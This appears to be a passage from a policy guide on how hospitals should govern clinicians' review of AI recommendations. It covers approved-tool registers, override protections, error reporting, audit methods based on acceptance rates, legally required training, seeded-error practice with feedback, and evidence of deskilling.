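| Whom to tell about errors | Raise concerns through the proper channels. | If a patient may be at risk, call the charge nurse at once. Report every error before the shift ends. The AI safety lead replies within five working days. |
| Changes and failures | The hospital monitors its tools continuously. | After an update, staff review every output until the safety lead has checked a new sample. If the sepsis software fails, nurses screen every patient by hand every four hours. |

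### Approved tools and named reviewers

The list of tools, or register, has to include software that staff may not think of as AI. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) explains how to complete a model policy. It counts a sepsis model built into the record software as an AI tool, even though the hospital licensed it as part of a larger contract. It also treats a clinician's own paid chatbot subscription as a public tool, because the hospital has no contract that protects the data. Each entry should give the tool's version, intended patients, known weaknesses and reviewer. Staff should be able to read the register, which would give them much of the information that the June version of AB 2575 would have let them request.

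A register won't stop staff from using other tools if the approved ones don't meet their needs. TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* reports a 2025 survey in which nearly 20% of health professionals had used an unauthorized AI tool. Half named the need to work faster as a main reason for such use. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, is responding by expanding secure access to Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. If a hospital banned chatbots without providing an alternative, clinicians would probably keep using them where the hospital couldn't audit that use.

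LLMs also make it hard to approve every use in advance. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a hospital platform on which staff wrote 752 of their own LLM tasks and ran them 15,322 times. Only two of the tasks had completed central review for use across the organisation. The paper recommends letting staff write tasks freely, logging all of them, and reviewing a task more closely as more people use it. That seems reasonable for tasks that summarize a record. But one wrong drug dose can kill, so a task that recommends doses needs approval before anyone uses it, even if few people will.

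The policy should assign review to a specific role and name a backup. If "the ward" is responsible for an alert, each nurse can assume that another has dealt with it. The Kansas guide suggests putting role titles in the policy and people's names in an appendix, so that the hospital doesn't have to revise the policy whenever someone leaves.

The reviewer must also be able to do the task unaided. The American College of Radiology's *Model Legislative Language* (2024), a draft law for legislators to adapt, would allow only a "qualified end-user" to use AI for medical images, meaning a licensed physician who can interpret the images without the AI and has training in the device. This requirement suits radiology, but the College's version for all AI medical devices also requires a physician. If a sepsis model counted as a device, a nurse could not be its qualified user, although nurses are often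 the first to see the alert and the patient. An employer can instead require that whoever reviews the output, physician or not, can assess the patient without it.

### Checks, time and authority

The policy should set two or three minimum checks for each tool, chosen for the errors that tool tends to make. Staff would probably skip parts of a longer list, and the hospital could then blame them for breaking a rule that nobody could follow. The law professor Nicholson Price similarly wants hospitals to give reviewers clear and limited roles that do not set them up to fail, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

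Employers have more reason to leave the clause on protected time vague than any other, because protected time costs money. Suppose a clinician receives 40 recommendations in an eight-hour shift and each needs six minutes of review, or four hours in total. If the roster allows one hour, the clinician has 90 seconds for each and can't do the written checks properly. The policy therefore has to settle in advance whether the department will add staff, postpone cases, move low-risk outputs to sampled review or turn a tool off when time runs out.

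The Kansas guide recommends that clinicians be able to override any alert without penalty, and it warns against workflows that penalize overrides implicitly. For example, a manager who ranks nurses by their override rates can discourage overrides without formally punishing anyone. The American College of Radiology's draft likewise protects the physician's authority to overrule the device "without pressure from the deployer or any other entity". Because the governor vetoed AB 2575, a clause in the employer's policy is the simplest way to give California clinicians similar reassurance, though it is weaker than a law.

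The Kansas guide adds that when a clinician's assessment differs from a diagnostic tool's, the clinician's judgment governs. The AI may still be right, so a policy can call for a second opinion on serious disagreements, as long as the clinician can act at once in an emergency and does not need the second person's consent.

### Records and error reports

The Kansas guide's sample wording for patients' records is a poor model. It describes the task the AI supported and adds that "final clinical decisions were made by the responsible licensed clinician". That sentence would be true whether the clinician reviewed the recommendation carefully or approved it unread. It supports the hospital's claim that a clinician was in charge, but it gives the next nurse no information. A note of which fact about the patient decided the clinician's choice would be more useful to both the hospital and the nurse.

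The guide sensibly advises hospitals to decide which uses belong in the patient's record and which belong only in internal documents, since recording everything takes time away from review. Software can log the tool's version, the time and the output automatically, so the clinician needs to write only the decision and the reason.

An instruction to report errors should name a person to call. The Kansas guide suggests a sequence of contacts, such as the charge nurse and then the chief medical officer, and tells hospitals to fill in every contact field. It calls for reports both when an alert may have contributed to harm and when a clinician's failure to act on an alert did. The second kind of report may expose a staff member's own mistake, so staff will make it only if they trust the employer's promise not to retaliate.

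The report also has to reach someone with the authority to change the tool. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that without structured oversight, clinicians' feedback may not reach those people. A deadline for replying helps, because a nurse who repeatedly reports the same false alarm and hears nothing is likely to stop reporting it.

### When a tool changes or fails

The policy should state who may approve, change, pause or withdraw a tool, as *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends. Under the Kansas guide, the chief medical officer can suspend a tool immediately for patient safety reasons, and the IT director can do so for cybersecurity reasons. In a small hospital, a senior nurse may need the same power overnight when neither of them can be reached.

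Hospital guidance on AI updates could borrow from AEGIS, a framework that researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute published in October 2026. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report from Newsbeast, lists the framework's four possible decisions on a new version: approve it, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review or reject it. Putting these options in writing makes it less likely that an update goes live simply because the developer released it.

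A stop rule sets in advance how many errors will trigger a suspension. Suppose the chest X-ray software is meant to find 95% of nodules, and the hospital tests each new version on 20 X-rays with confirmed nodules, suspending it after four or more misses. If the software still found 95%, the hospital would suspend it wrongly only about 2% of the time. The hospital would suspend it about 89% of the time if the rate had fallen to 70%, but only about 35% of the time if the rate had fallen to 85%, so it would need more X-rays to detect a smaller decline reliably. A single failure can also justify suspension if it is serious enough, such as an update that attaches results to the wrong patients.

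Suspending a tool can also harm patients if staff have stopped doing the work it did. The policy needs a fallback for each important tool, and staff need to practise it. The Kansas guide makes this point about software that writes notes from recorded consultations, which may stop working when a rural hospital loses its internet connection.

### What the main guidance documents ask for

Four documents are the likeliest starting points for a US employer, and they differ in purpose and detail.

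In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen's *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* summarizes the guidance's requirements under seven headings, including governance, monitoring, reporting of safety events and training. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, made 14 recommendations on AI in diagnosis in its 2026 report on safety concerns. The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* lists them all.

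| Document | Most useful to a policy writer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 | Closer monitoring of tools that more directly affect patient care, and confidential reporting of AI safety events | Leaves many details to each hospital |
| ECRI, 2026 | Recording how AI affected the diagnosis, and investigating staff concerns | Calls for clear roles but does not propose any |
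| Kansas Health Institute, 2026 | Fields for named roles, contacts and deadlines, and a clear rule on overrides | Sample record wording that would fit any patient |
| American College of Radiology, 2024 draft | A reviewer who can do the task unaided and overrule the AI without pressure | Accepts a bare count of overrides |

The Kansas template is the best place to start because a hospital can fill it in. ECRI's recommendation to document how AI affects the diagnostic process would improve the template's sample record wording, and the radiologists' definition of a qualified user gives a stricter test for choosing reviewers.

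Neither ECRI's recommendations nor the radiologists' draft mentions time for review. The Kansas guide comes closer. It notes that developers often calibrate alerts to the response times of larger, better-staffed hospitals, and advises hospitals to consider their actual staffing when checking for alert fatigue. An employer could follow any of these documents and still give reviewers too little time.

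None of the four is binding by itself. The College's text is a draft law, and Palmieri and colleagues noted in December 2025 that the Joint Commission had not made its guidance a condition of accreditation. They still expect the guidance to affect lawsuits, because courts consider respected guidance when deciding what reasonable care requires. A physician could cite it to argue that the hospital, rather than the physician, was responsible for testing and monitoring the tool.

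The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar view of responsibility in its October 2026 framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a policy is badly drafted if it makes the clinician responsible for every error but leaves the roster, the software settings and the accuracy data to management.

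### Whether small hospitals can do this

Palmieri and colleagues doubt that small hospitals can carry out the Joint Commission's guidance. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small community hospital is more likely to buy a ready-made tool and trust the developer's assurances. In research they cite, 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally, and only 44% had used their own data to test it for bias. Price also points out that care is most rushed in the settings with the least money.

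Regulatory clearance does not make up for the missing tests. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 devices had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Unregistered or unpublished studies may exist, but a small hospital could not consult them.

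The criticism is stronger for testing than for the rest of a policy. Naming a reviewer, banning penalties for overrides and listing a phone number cost very little. The Kansas guide suggests that in a small hospital the chief executive, a quality or compliance lead, an IT manager and a clinical leader can divide the work. One person can hold several roles if someone else can cover the critical ones during an absence.

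Much of the testing could be done once for many hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues compare this to licensing, where hospitals rely on state agencies to establish that a physician is competent. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to evaluate AI tools, an approach the Biden administration favoured and the Trump administration opposes. Critics fear that an industry-heavy coalition would entrench the dominant companies. That worry is reasonable, but public funding or independent control of the laboratories could reduce the risk.

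Hospitals can also pool their results, as the American College of Radiology proposes through national registries. A small hospital that gets ten outputs a week from a tool would need 30 weeks to collect the sample of about 300 described earlier. Ten such hospitals together would need three weeks. The pooled error rate is an average across the group, so one hospital with unusual patients or old equipment could still have a much higher rate.

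Each hospital has to answer some questions itself, such as whether a nurse can reach the bedside soon enough after an alert at night. A small hospital should also ask the developer whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like its own, and write down the answer even if it is "not tested", as the Kansas guide advises. If the hospital can neither test a high-risk tool nor use a relevant test done elsewhere, it may be better off without the tool. Existing AMA policy, reproduced in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026), opposes using AI whose risks an institution cannot mitigate.

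Larger organisations may not be well prepared either. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders. Most of their organisations evaluated the AI tools they bought, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that the workflow ran properly, while others meant measuring accuracy, bias and safety over time. A hospital that relies on another's validation should find out which kind was done.

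### How to audit the reviews

A signed policy and a completed training record do not show that anyone is reviewing properly. An auditor has to look at cases.

#### Choosing and judging the cases

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, warns that ad hoc review by clinicians is likely to miss important kinds of failure. A hospital that examines only complaints and injuries will miss wrong recommendations that staff accepted and nobody recognized as wrong. An audit therefore needs a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as a sample of overrides. For tools that flag problems, it also needs to include patients whose problem the tool did not flag.

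The auditor should decide what the right recommendation was before seeing what the AI or the reviewer concluded, to avoid anchoring on either. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of errors in clinical AI and how to correct them, offers a useful procedure in which annotators see each case without the AI system's name and can write their own correction before seeing one drafted by a model. A senior colleague reviews a random 10% of the remaining items, which gives some check on the annotators.

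The annotators in that study judge a decision on the evidence available when it occurred. Hospital auditors should judge reviewers the same way. Suppose a nurse examines a patient after an alert, finds normal vital signs, plans a recheck and dismisses the alert, and the patient develops sepsis the next day. The alert may have been right, but the nurse may still have reviewed it well. If the audit treats every bad outcome as a bad review, staff will learn to accept alerts to protect themselves.

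#### Time and outcomes

Software logs can record how long a recommendation was open before the clinician accepted it. A very short time is a reason to look at the case but doesn't prove carelessness, because a nurse may have examined the patient before opening the alert. A long time may only mean that the clinician was interrupted. Time data are more reliable for judging whether the employer gives staff enough time for reviews. If the policy allows six minutes per review and the ward handled 200 recommendations last month, the rosters should include 20 hours for the work.

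Patient outcomes matter most, but they are hard to attribute to clinician review. A fall in sepsis deaths may come from better review, a new antibiotic protocol or a milder winter. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* advises choosing the outcomes in advance and agreeing how to divide the credit when several projects run at once. To assess review itself, auditors can use outcomes more directly tied to it, such as delayed antibiotics after a clinician dismisses an alert or unnecessary scans after a clinician accepts one.

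#### Two wards with the same override rate

Suppose two wards each receive 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrides 20 recommendations. Ward A overrides 18 wrong recommendations and 2 correct ones, while Ward B overrides 2 wrong ones and 18 correct ones.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 of 20 (10%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
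| Correct recommendations accepted | 178 of 180 (99%) | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| Overrides that were right | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Errors left after review | 4 | 36 |

If staff had accepted every recommendation, each ward would have had 20 errors. Review removed 16 errors in Ward A and added 16 in Ward B, assuming that a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation then makes the right decision.

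Ward B accepted 90% of the correct recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. On average, it would have done just as well by rejecting every tenth recommendation without reading it. Yet the American College of Radiology's draft sets the minimum record as the number or percentage of overrides, which would be identical for the two wards. A target for the override rate wouldn't distinguish them either, since both wards would meet it.

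The useful measure is the acceptance rate, calculated separately for correct and incorrect AI recommendations. An auditor can estimate both rates without checking all 200 cases on each ward, for example by examining all 20 overrides and a random 30 of the 180 accepted recommendations. At ten minutes a case, that takes a little over eight hours per ward. In Ward B, the 30 accepted recommendations would include three wrong ones on average, and the chance of finding no wrong ones is only about 3%. In Ward A, that chance is about 69%.

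Overrides and acceptances need different weights because the auditor examines every override but only one in six acceptances. In Ward B the auditor would find two wrong recommendations that staff rejected and, typically, three that they accepted. Those three represent about 18 accepted errors, so the ward caught two out of about 20, or 10%. Without the weights, the catch rate would appear to be two out of five, or 40%.

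Small differences between wards may be due to chance. If 12 of 20 overrides were right on one ward and nine of 20 on another, the hospital should collect more cases before drawing a conclusion. A gap as large as 18 to two needs an explanation, but the staff may not be at fault. Ward B's software may receive blood pressure readings late, or its nurses may be agency staff with no training in the tool. If the hospital disciplines nurses for their overrides, it will break its own policy and lose the honest records that the next audit depends on.

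### Keeping oversight going after launch

Hospitals may do much less of this than their policies imply. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way to continue clinician oversight after launch. The researchers proposed a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

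Yesil's title overstates this finding. The review shows that 12 studies did not report continuing oversight, but the hospitals may still have had some. A paper about a launch may also be published before there is much later oversight to describe. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) provides a counterexample, a deployed agent whose governance combines live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring, but it also calls such implementations rare. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools never receive a systematic re-evaluation. The review's finding is probably right about the general pattern, though 12 studies cannot establish how common it is.

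US hospitals regularly review each physician's performance instead of waiting for an injury or a complaint. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes similar continuing oversight for AI tools, because complaints and serious incidents alone are unlikely to reveal how a tool is changing.

Matthew Gold, a physician, submitted a more demanding proposal to the AMA's section for hospital medical staffs in April 2026. Under Gold's resolution, the AMA would recommend regular physician-led meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations since the last meeting. They would also consider proposed treatments and any delayed consequences of earlier care. Gold points out that hospital departments already hold meetings to assess care and patient safety.

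Henry's article *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* does not list Gold's resolution among the AI measures from the AMA's 2026 annual meeting. It reports that delegates adopted policies on transparency, training for AI-written notes and best practices for safety monitoring. It does not mention a vote on the resolution, so delegates did not necessarily reject it.

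Reviewing every patient would be impractical in many hospitals. Where software calculates a sepsis risk for all inpatients, "all patients whose care involved AI" means everyone on the wards. Discussing 400 patients a month for five minutes each would take more than 33 hours of meetings. Physician-led meetings could also miss much of what happens to alerts unless the nurses who answer them attend.

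A smaller version of Gold's idea seems worth adopting. A one-hour monthly meeting can cover about 12 cases. The hospital could include every case of serious harm first, then randomly select a few overrides and a few accepted recommendations. Someone from the team that controls the software should attend, since many remedies will be changes to a threshold, a screen or a roster. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* treats such changes as the evidence that oversight is working. If the minutes show no change to the tool, the policy or the staffing in a year, the hospital should ask whether the meeting has the authority to make one.

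## What mandatory training should contain

When an audit shows that reviewers miss AI errors, employers often think first of training them. European Union law already requires some training. There is little evidence on whether training helps clinicians catch AI errors, but the best available study of training methods supports practice with immediate feedback.

### The legal duties

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and recognize its risks. It has applied since 2 February 2025 to every deployer, including a clinic whose only AI tool drafts letters. Deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this on 27 July 2026, and deployers must now take measures to "support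 the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any individual's level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out both wordings. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones most.

A hospital can therefore comply even if a nurse who took its course still misses AI errors. But its measures must take into account staff members' experience and training, the setting, and the patients on whom they use AI, so one generic video for both radiologists and ward nurses would be hard to defend.

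Article 26(2) sets a higher standard for high-risk systems by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A certificate of attendance is evidence of training but doesn't establish competence. Training also doesn't give staff authority or support, so a hospital that trained its nurses well but forbade them to override the AI would still break the rule.

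This duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. It applies to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic that keeps its old X-ray software could therefore be exempt from Article 26(2) for years.

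The United States appears to have no general federal law that requires clinicians to train in reviewing AI recommendations. Federal privacy rules require hospitals to train staff in handling patient data, which covers pasting a record into a public chatbot but not judging the chatbot's answer. California's AB 1979 does not prescribe a course, though a hospital could present training as one of its "reasonable steps". The Joint Commission's guidance recommends training but is not binding. Negligence law gives US employers another reason to train staff, since a patient could argue that a hospital was careless to give them a tool without teaching them its weaknesses.

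### What training achieves

Physicians who took the 20-hour course in Qazi's trial were still influenced by flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The team's other trials have the same limitation, because all the participants in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* and in the later test of warning cues had trained in AI.

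In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried a shorter exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Those who had done worst without AI gained most, though they also had the most room to improve.

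The students seemed able to tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated it more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. All the students heard the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether the lecture protected anyone. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such practice with a teacher-led discussion, which seems wise because a student whose answer got worse would otherwise have no way of knowing.

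A simple warning seems to do little. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) randomly assigned 186 fourth-year medical students to see or not see a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. These students also already gave the advice little weight, so a warning might do more for people who trust AI too much.

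#### Why feedback matters

The best evidence on how to train clinicians comes from outside medicine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually an LLM. The LLM argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

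When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful LLM 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had not learned from experience alone which LLM to trust.

These participants were not clinicians, and an adviser that is always wrong is much easier to detect than a medical tool that is wrong once in 20 cases. The result still matters for hospitals because clinicians get so little feedback in ordinary work. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert at the end of a shift may never learn what happened to the patient. In training, clinicians can find out within seconds whether their decision was right.

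#### Recognizing an error and correcting it

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) investigated why an earlier attempt to teach people an LLM's weaknesses had not made their answers more accurate. In the paper's own experiment, teaching helped people predict when the LLM would fail but did not similarly improve the accuracy of the answers they gave with the LLM's help. This can happen because a person can correctly suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

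AI training cannot make up for missing medical knowledge, but it can teach a doctor who doubts an answer to stop and ask a colleague. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, 148 final-year students assessed ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of them wrong. For the median answer, 56% of the students correctly judged whether it was right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

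Apparently no trial has given trained and untrained clinicians the same mix of right and wrong AI recommendations. A hospital with ten wards could run one cheaply by training the clinicians in five randomly chosen wards, then testing clinicians in all ten before training the rest.

### A programme for staff

Nobody has established which course works best, so a sensible programme is short, consists mostly of practice and measures its results. The times below are starting points for a hypothetical hospital.

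| Part | Who takes it | When | Paid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common core | All reviewers, and managers who set their rosters | Before using any AI tool | 1 hour |
| Tool-specific practice | Everyone who reviews that tool's output | Before using the tool | 1 hour |
| Cases with seeded errors | The same staff | Before using the tool, then every six months | 1 hour |
| Overriding and reporting | The same staff | With the first set of cases | 30 minutes |
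| Supervision | Senior clinicians, charge nurses and teachers | Before supervising others | 2 hours |
| Update training | Everyone who reviews that tool's output | Before a new version goes live | 15 minutes to 1 hour |

The requirement has to cover agency, temporary and night staff, who may have the least help nearby when a recommendation looks wrong. Staff are more likely to do the cases properly if they have protected time for them. Three and a half hours of initial training for 300 nurses comes to 1,050 hours, so employers may be tempted to have staff click through a module at home instead, but US employers generally have to pay hourly staff for mandatory training even then.

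#### The common core

The core should teach the eight steps of a review, both kinds of automation bias, the harm from wrongful overrides, and the employer's rules. Much of this can be taught by demonstration. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study that would make a useful exercise. Omar and colleagues put one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value, into each of 300 case descriptions. Six LLMs elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their answers on average, and in 44% when the instructions warned them to be careful. Newer models may do better, so a hospital should run the exercise with the model its staff use. Clinicians who watch an LLM argue confidently from a mistyped result will see why they need to check the data first.

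#### Practice with the actual tool

TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* describes how three US health systems train their staff. NYU Langone Health first runs a new tool in the background for months, then sends its alerts to a small group of physician leaders. This shows how the tool behaves locally before most clinicians see it, and its errors can become training cases. Vanderbilt University Medical Center lets clinicians practise in a simulated version of their usual software. Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt cautions that people in a simulation have an hour set aside and no pager going off, so Vanderbilt also places experienced users beside their colleagues when a tool goes live.

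NYU Langone found that clinicians dismissed fewer alerts once the first screen showed how the tool had weighed the patient's data, which is encouraging only if the alerts were right. Mayo Clinic checks after 90 days how often clinicians return to a tool. Like the dismissal rate, this doesn't show whether training has taught clinicians to judge the tool's recommendations, because they can use it every day without questioning it.

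Tool-specific practice should concentrate on the weaknesses that matter most. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing them:

coverage = errors in this group of cases / all the tool's errors

error ratio = errors in this group / correct results in this group

Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and 20 of those errors occur among 60 pregnant patients. The coverage is 20/50, or 40%, and the error ratio is 20/40, or 0.5. A rule to take extra care in pregnancy would be worth teaching because it is easy to remember and applies to 40% of the errors. In medicine, a much lower error ratio can justify a warning if the possible harm is severe.

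Better models may have fewer error patterns to teach. In a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types on which GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such type, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Staff who learn a tool's known weaknesses therefore still need a general method for catching its other errors.

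#### Seeded errors with immediate feedback

A seeded error is a known mistake that the trainer places in a case. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends an independent first assessment and a pause whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *Potential for Bias in AI and Medical Imaging*, written by Hodder and published by the American College of Radiology, similarly suggests turning AI's errors into lessons for the people who work with it. Real errors from the hospital's own tool make the best cases, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

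Each set should include missed problems as well as wrong suggestions. For example, a nurse might see a deteriorating patient with no alert, or a doctor might see a treatment plan that omits a necessary test. As soon as the trainee decides, the software or the trainer gives the right answer and points to the fact that should have revealed it.

Practice cases with too many AI errors could make clinicians trust the tool too little. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues tended to trust the LLM at first and relied on it less as they saw it make mistakes. A clinician who practises on cases where the AI is wrong half the time may come to distrust a tool that is right 95% of the time. Trainers should state the tool's real error rate and make errors rarer in later sets of cases.

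#### Overriding, reporting and supervising

Staff can rehearse acting on their doubts in awkward situations, such as calling a doctor about a patient the software has not flagged or disagreeing with a senior colleague who accepts the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises trainees to practise disagreeing with AI aloud at team meetings. It also suggests writing one line each time the radiologist overrules the software or defers to it. After a year, these notes would show where the tool fails in that department. Trainees should finish by filing a practice error report in the real reporting system, so they know where to find it.

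Supervisors need extra training because they assess other people's reviews. They should learn why an override rate is a poor measure of quality and how to respond to a report without punishing the person who made it. Supervisors who teach also need a way to see a trainee's own reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes DEFT-AI, a method in which trainees state their diagnostic reasoning before they look at the AI's recommendation. For cases where the trainee's reasoning conflicts with the recommendation, *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026) proposes four stages: bring the disagreement into the open, explore it, evaluate the evidence and decide.

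#### Retraining after updates

Retraining should follow events such as a new version of the tool, a new use or patient group, an audit that finds clinicians catching a smaller share of the tool's errors, or a clinician's return from long leave. Repeating the same course every year would miss changes made in between and bore the staff who remember it. A changed screen may need only a 15-minute briefing, but if an update changes which errors the tool makes, staff need new practice cases because their old experience could mislead them.

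### What a short test can show

Suppose a clinician catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, or 80%. With 20 different cases the result might have been higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a range for the clinician's true detection rate:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.80), n is the number of errors (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 58% to 92%, so the clinician may miss anywhere from about one error in 12 to two in five. Even a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 84%.

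A pass mark of 16 would therefore sort clinicians badly:

| True detection rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

More than a third of clinicians who really catch 80% of errors would fail the test. If the hospital allowed one retake with new cases, a clinician who catches 70% of errors would have a 42% chance of passing overall.

A longer test is more precise but quickly becomes impractical. If a clinician caught 160 of 200 errors, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%, but at five minutes a case, reviewing the errors alone would take almost 17 hours. A hospital can instead combine the results of ten clinicians who each see 20 errors. This gives a useful estimate for the group, provided they do not all see the same few cases, but it is not enough to certify any one of them.

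#### Why the test needs correct recommendations

If every recommendation in the test is wrong, a clinician can get full marks by rejecting all of them. The test therefore has to include correct recommendations, and clinicians should not know how many.

Suppose the clinician who caught 16 of 20 errors also saw 40 correct recommendations and rejected two, or 5%. If the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 real cases, then at these rates the clinician would correct 40 errors and introduce about 48 by overriding correct advice. The test also gives only a rough estimate of the wrongful override rate, since two out of 40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

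The test should also record separately whether the clinician noticed that a recommendation was wrong and whether they then chose the right action. A clinician who notices errors but replaces them with other errors needs clinical teaching or a colleague's help, not more practice at spotting AI mistakes.

#### Whether access should depend on passing

Clinicians should get access to the tool only after completing the training and demonstrating a few basic skills. They should be able to say what the tool is for, find the data behind a recommendation, override the recommendation and report an error. An assessor can check these skills directly, and anyone who fails can practise and try again the same day.

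Detection scores are too imprecise to be the only basis for deciding who may use a tool. Clinicians with low scores should be given more cases and work for a period with a colleague who also checks the output. But someone who catches only 5 of 20 errors almost certainly has a serious problem, and should not be the only reviewer of high-risk recommendations until it is resolved.

Withholding some tools from untrained staff would be unsafe. If sepsis alerts appear on every nurse's screen, hiding them from an untrained agency nurse could delay a patient's treatment. The ward should instead assign the alerts to a trained colleague and tell the agency nurse whom to call.

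### Keeping the skill to work without AI

A reviewer has to be able to judge the case without AI, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability, an effect called deskilling. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, in which trainees never develop a skill, and mis-skilling, in which AI errors reinforce bad habits.

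#### The colonoscopy study

The most prominent evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

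Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. It covered only a few months at four centres and cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered if they had stopped using AI.

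Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become less attentive when working without the software. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites research in which automation changed where people looked and made them cross-check information less often. Inattention may be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but a missed adenoma is just as dangerous to the patient in either case.

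#### Evidence that AI can teach

Other studies suggest that clinicians can learn from AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians who used AI Consult, a tool that checks their decisions and shows a red alert for serious concerns. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians without the tool. The first check covers work done before clinicians saw any alert for that visit, so the drop suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. However, the same AI rated their work, so they may partly have learned to write notes that it rated more favorably.

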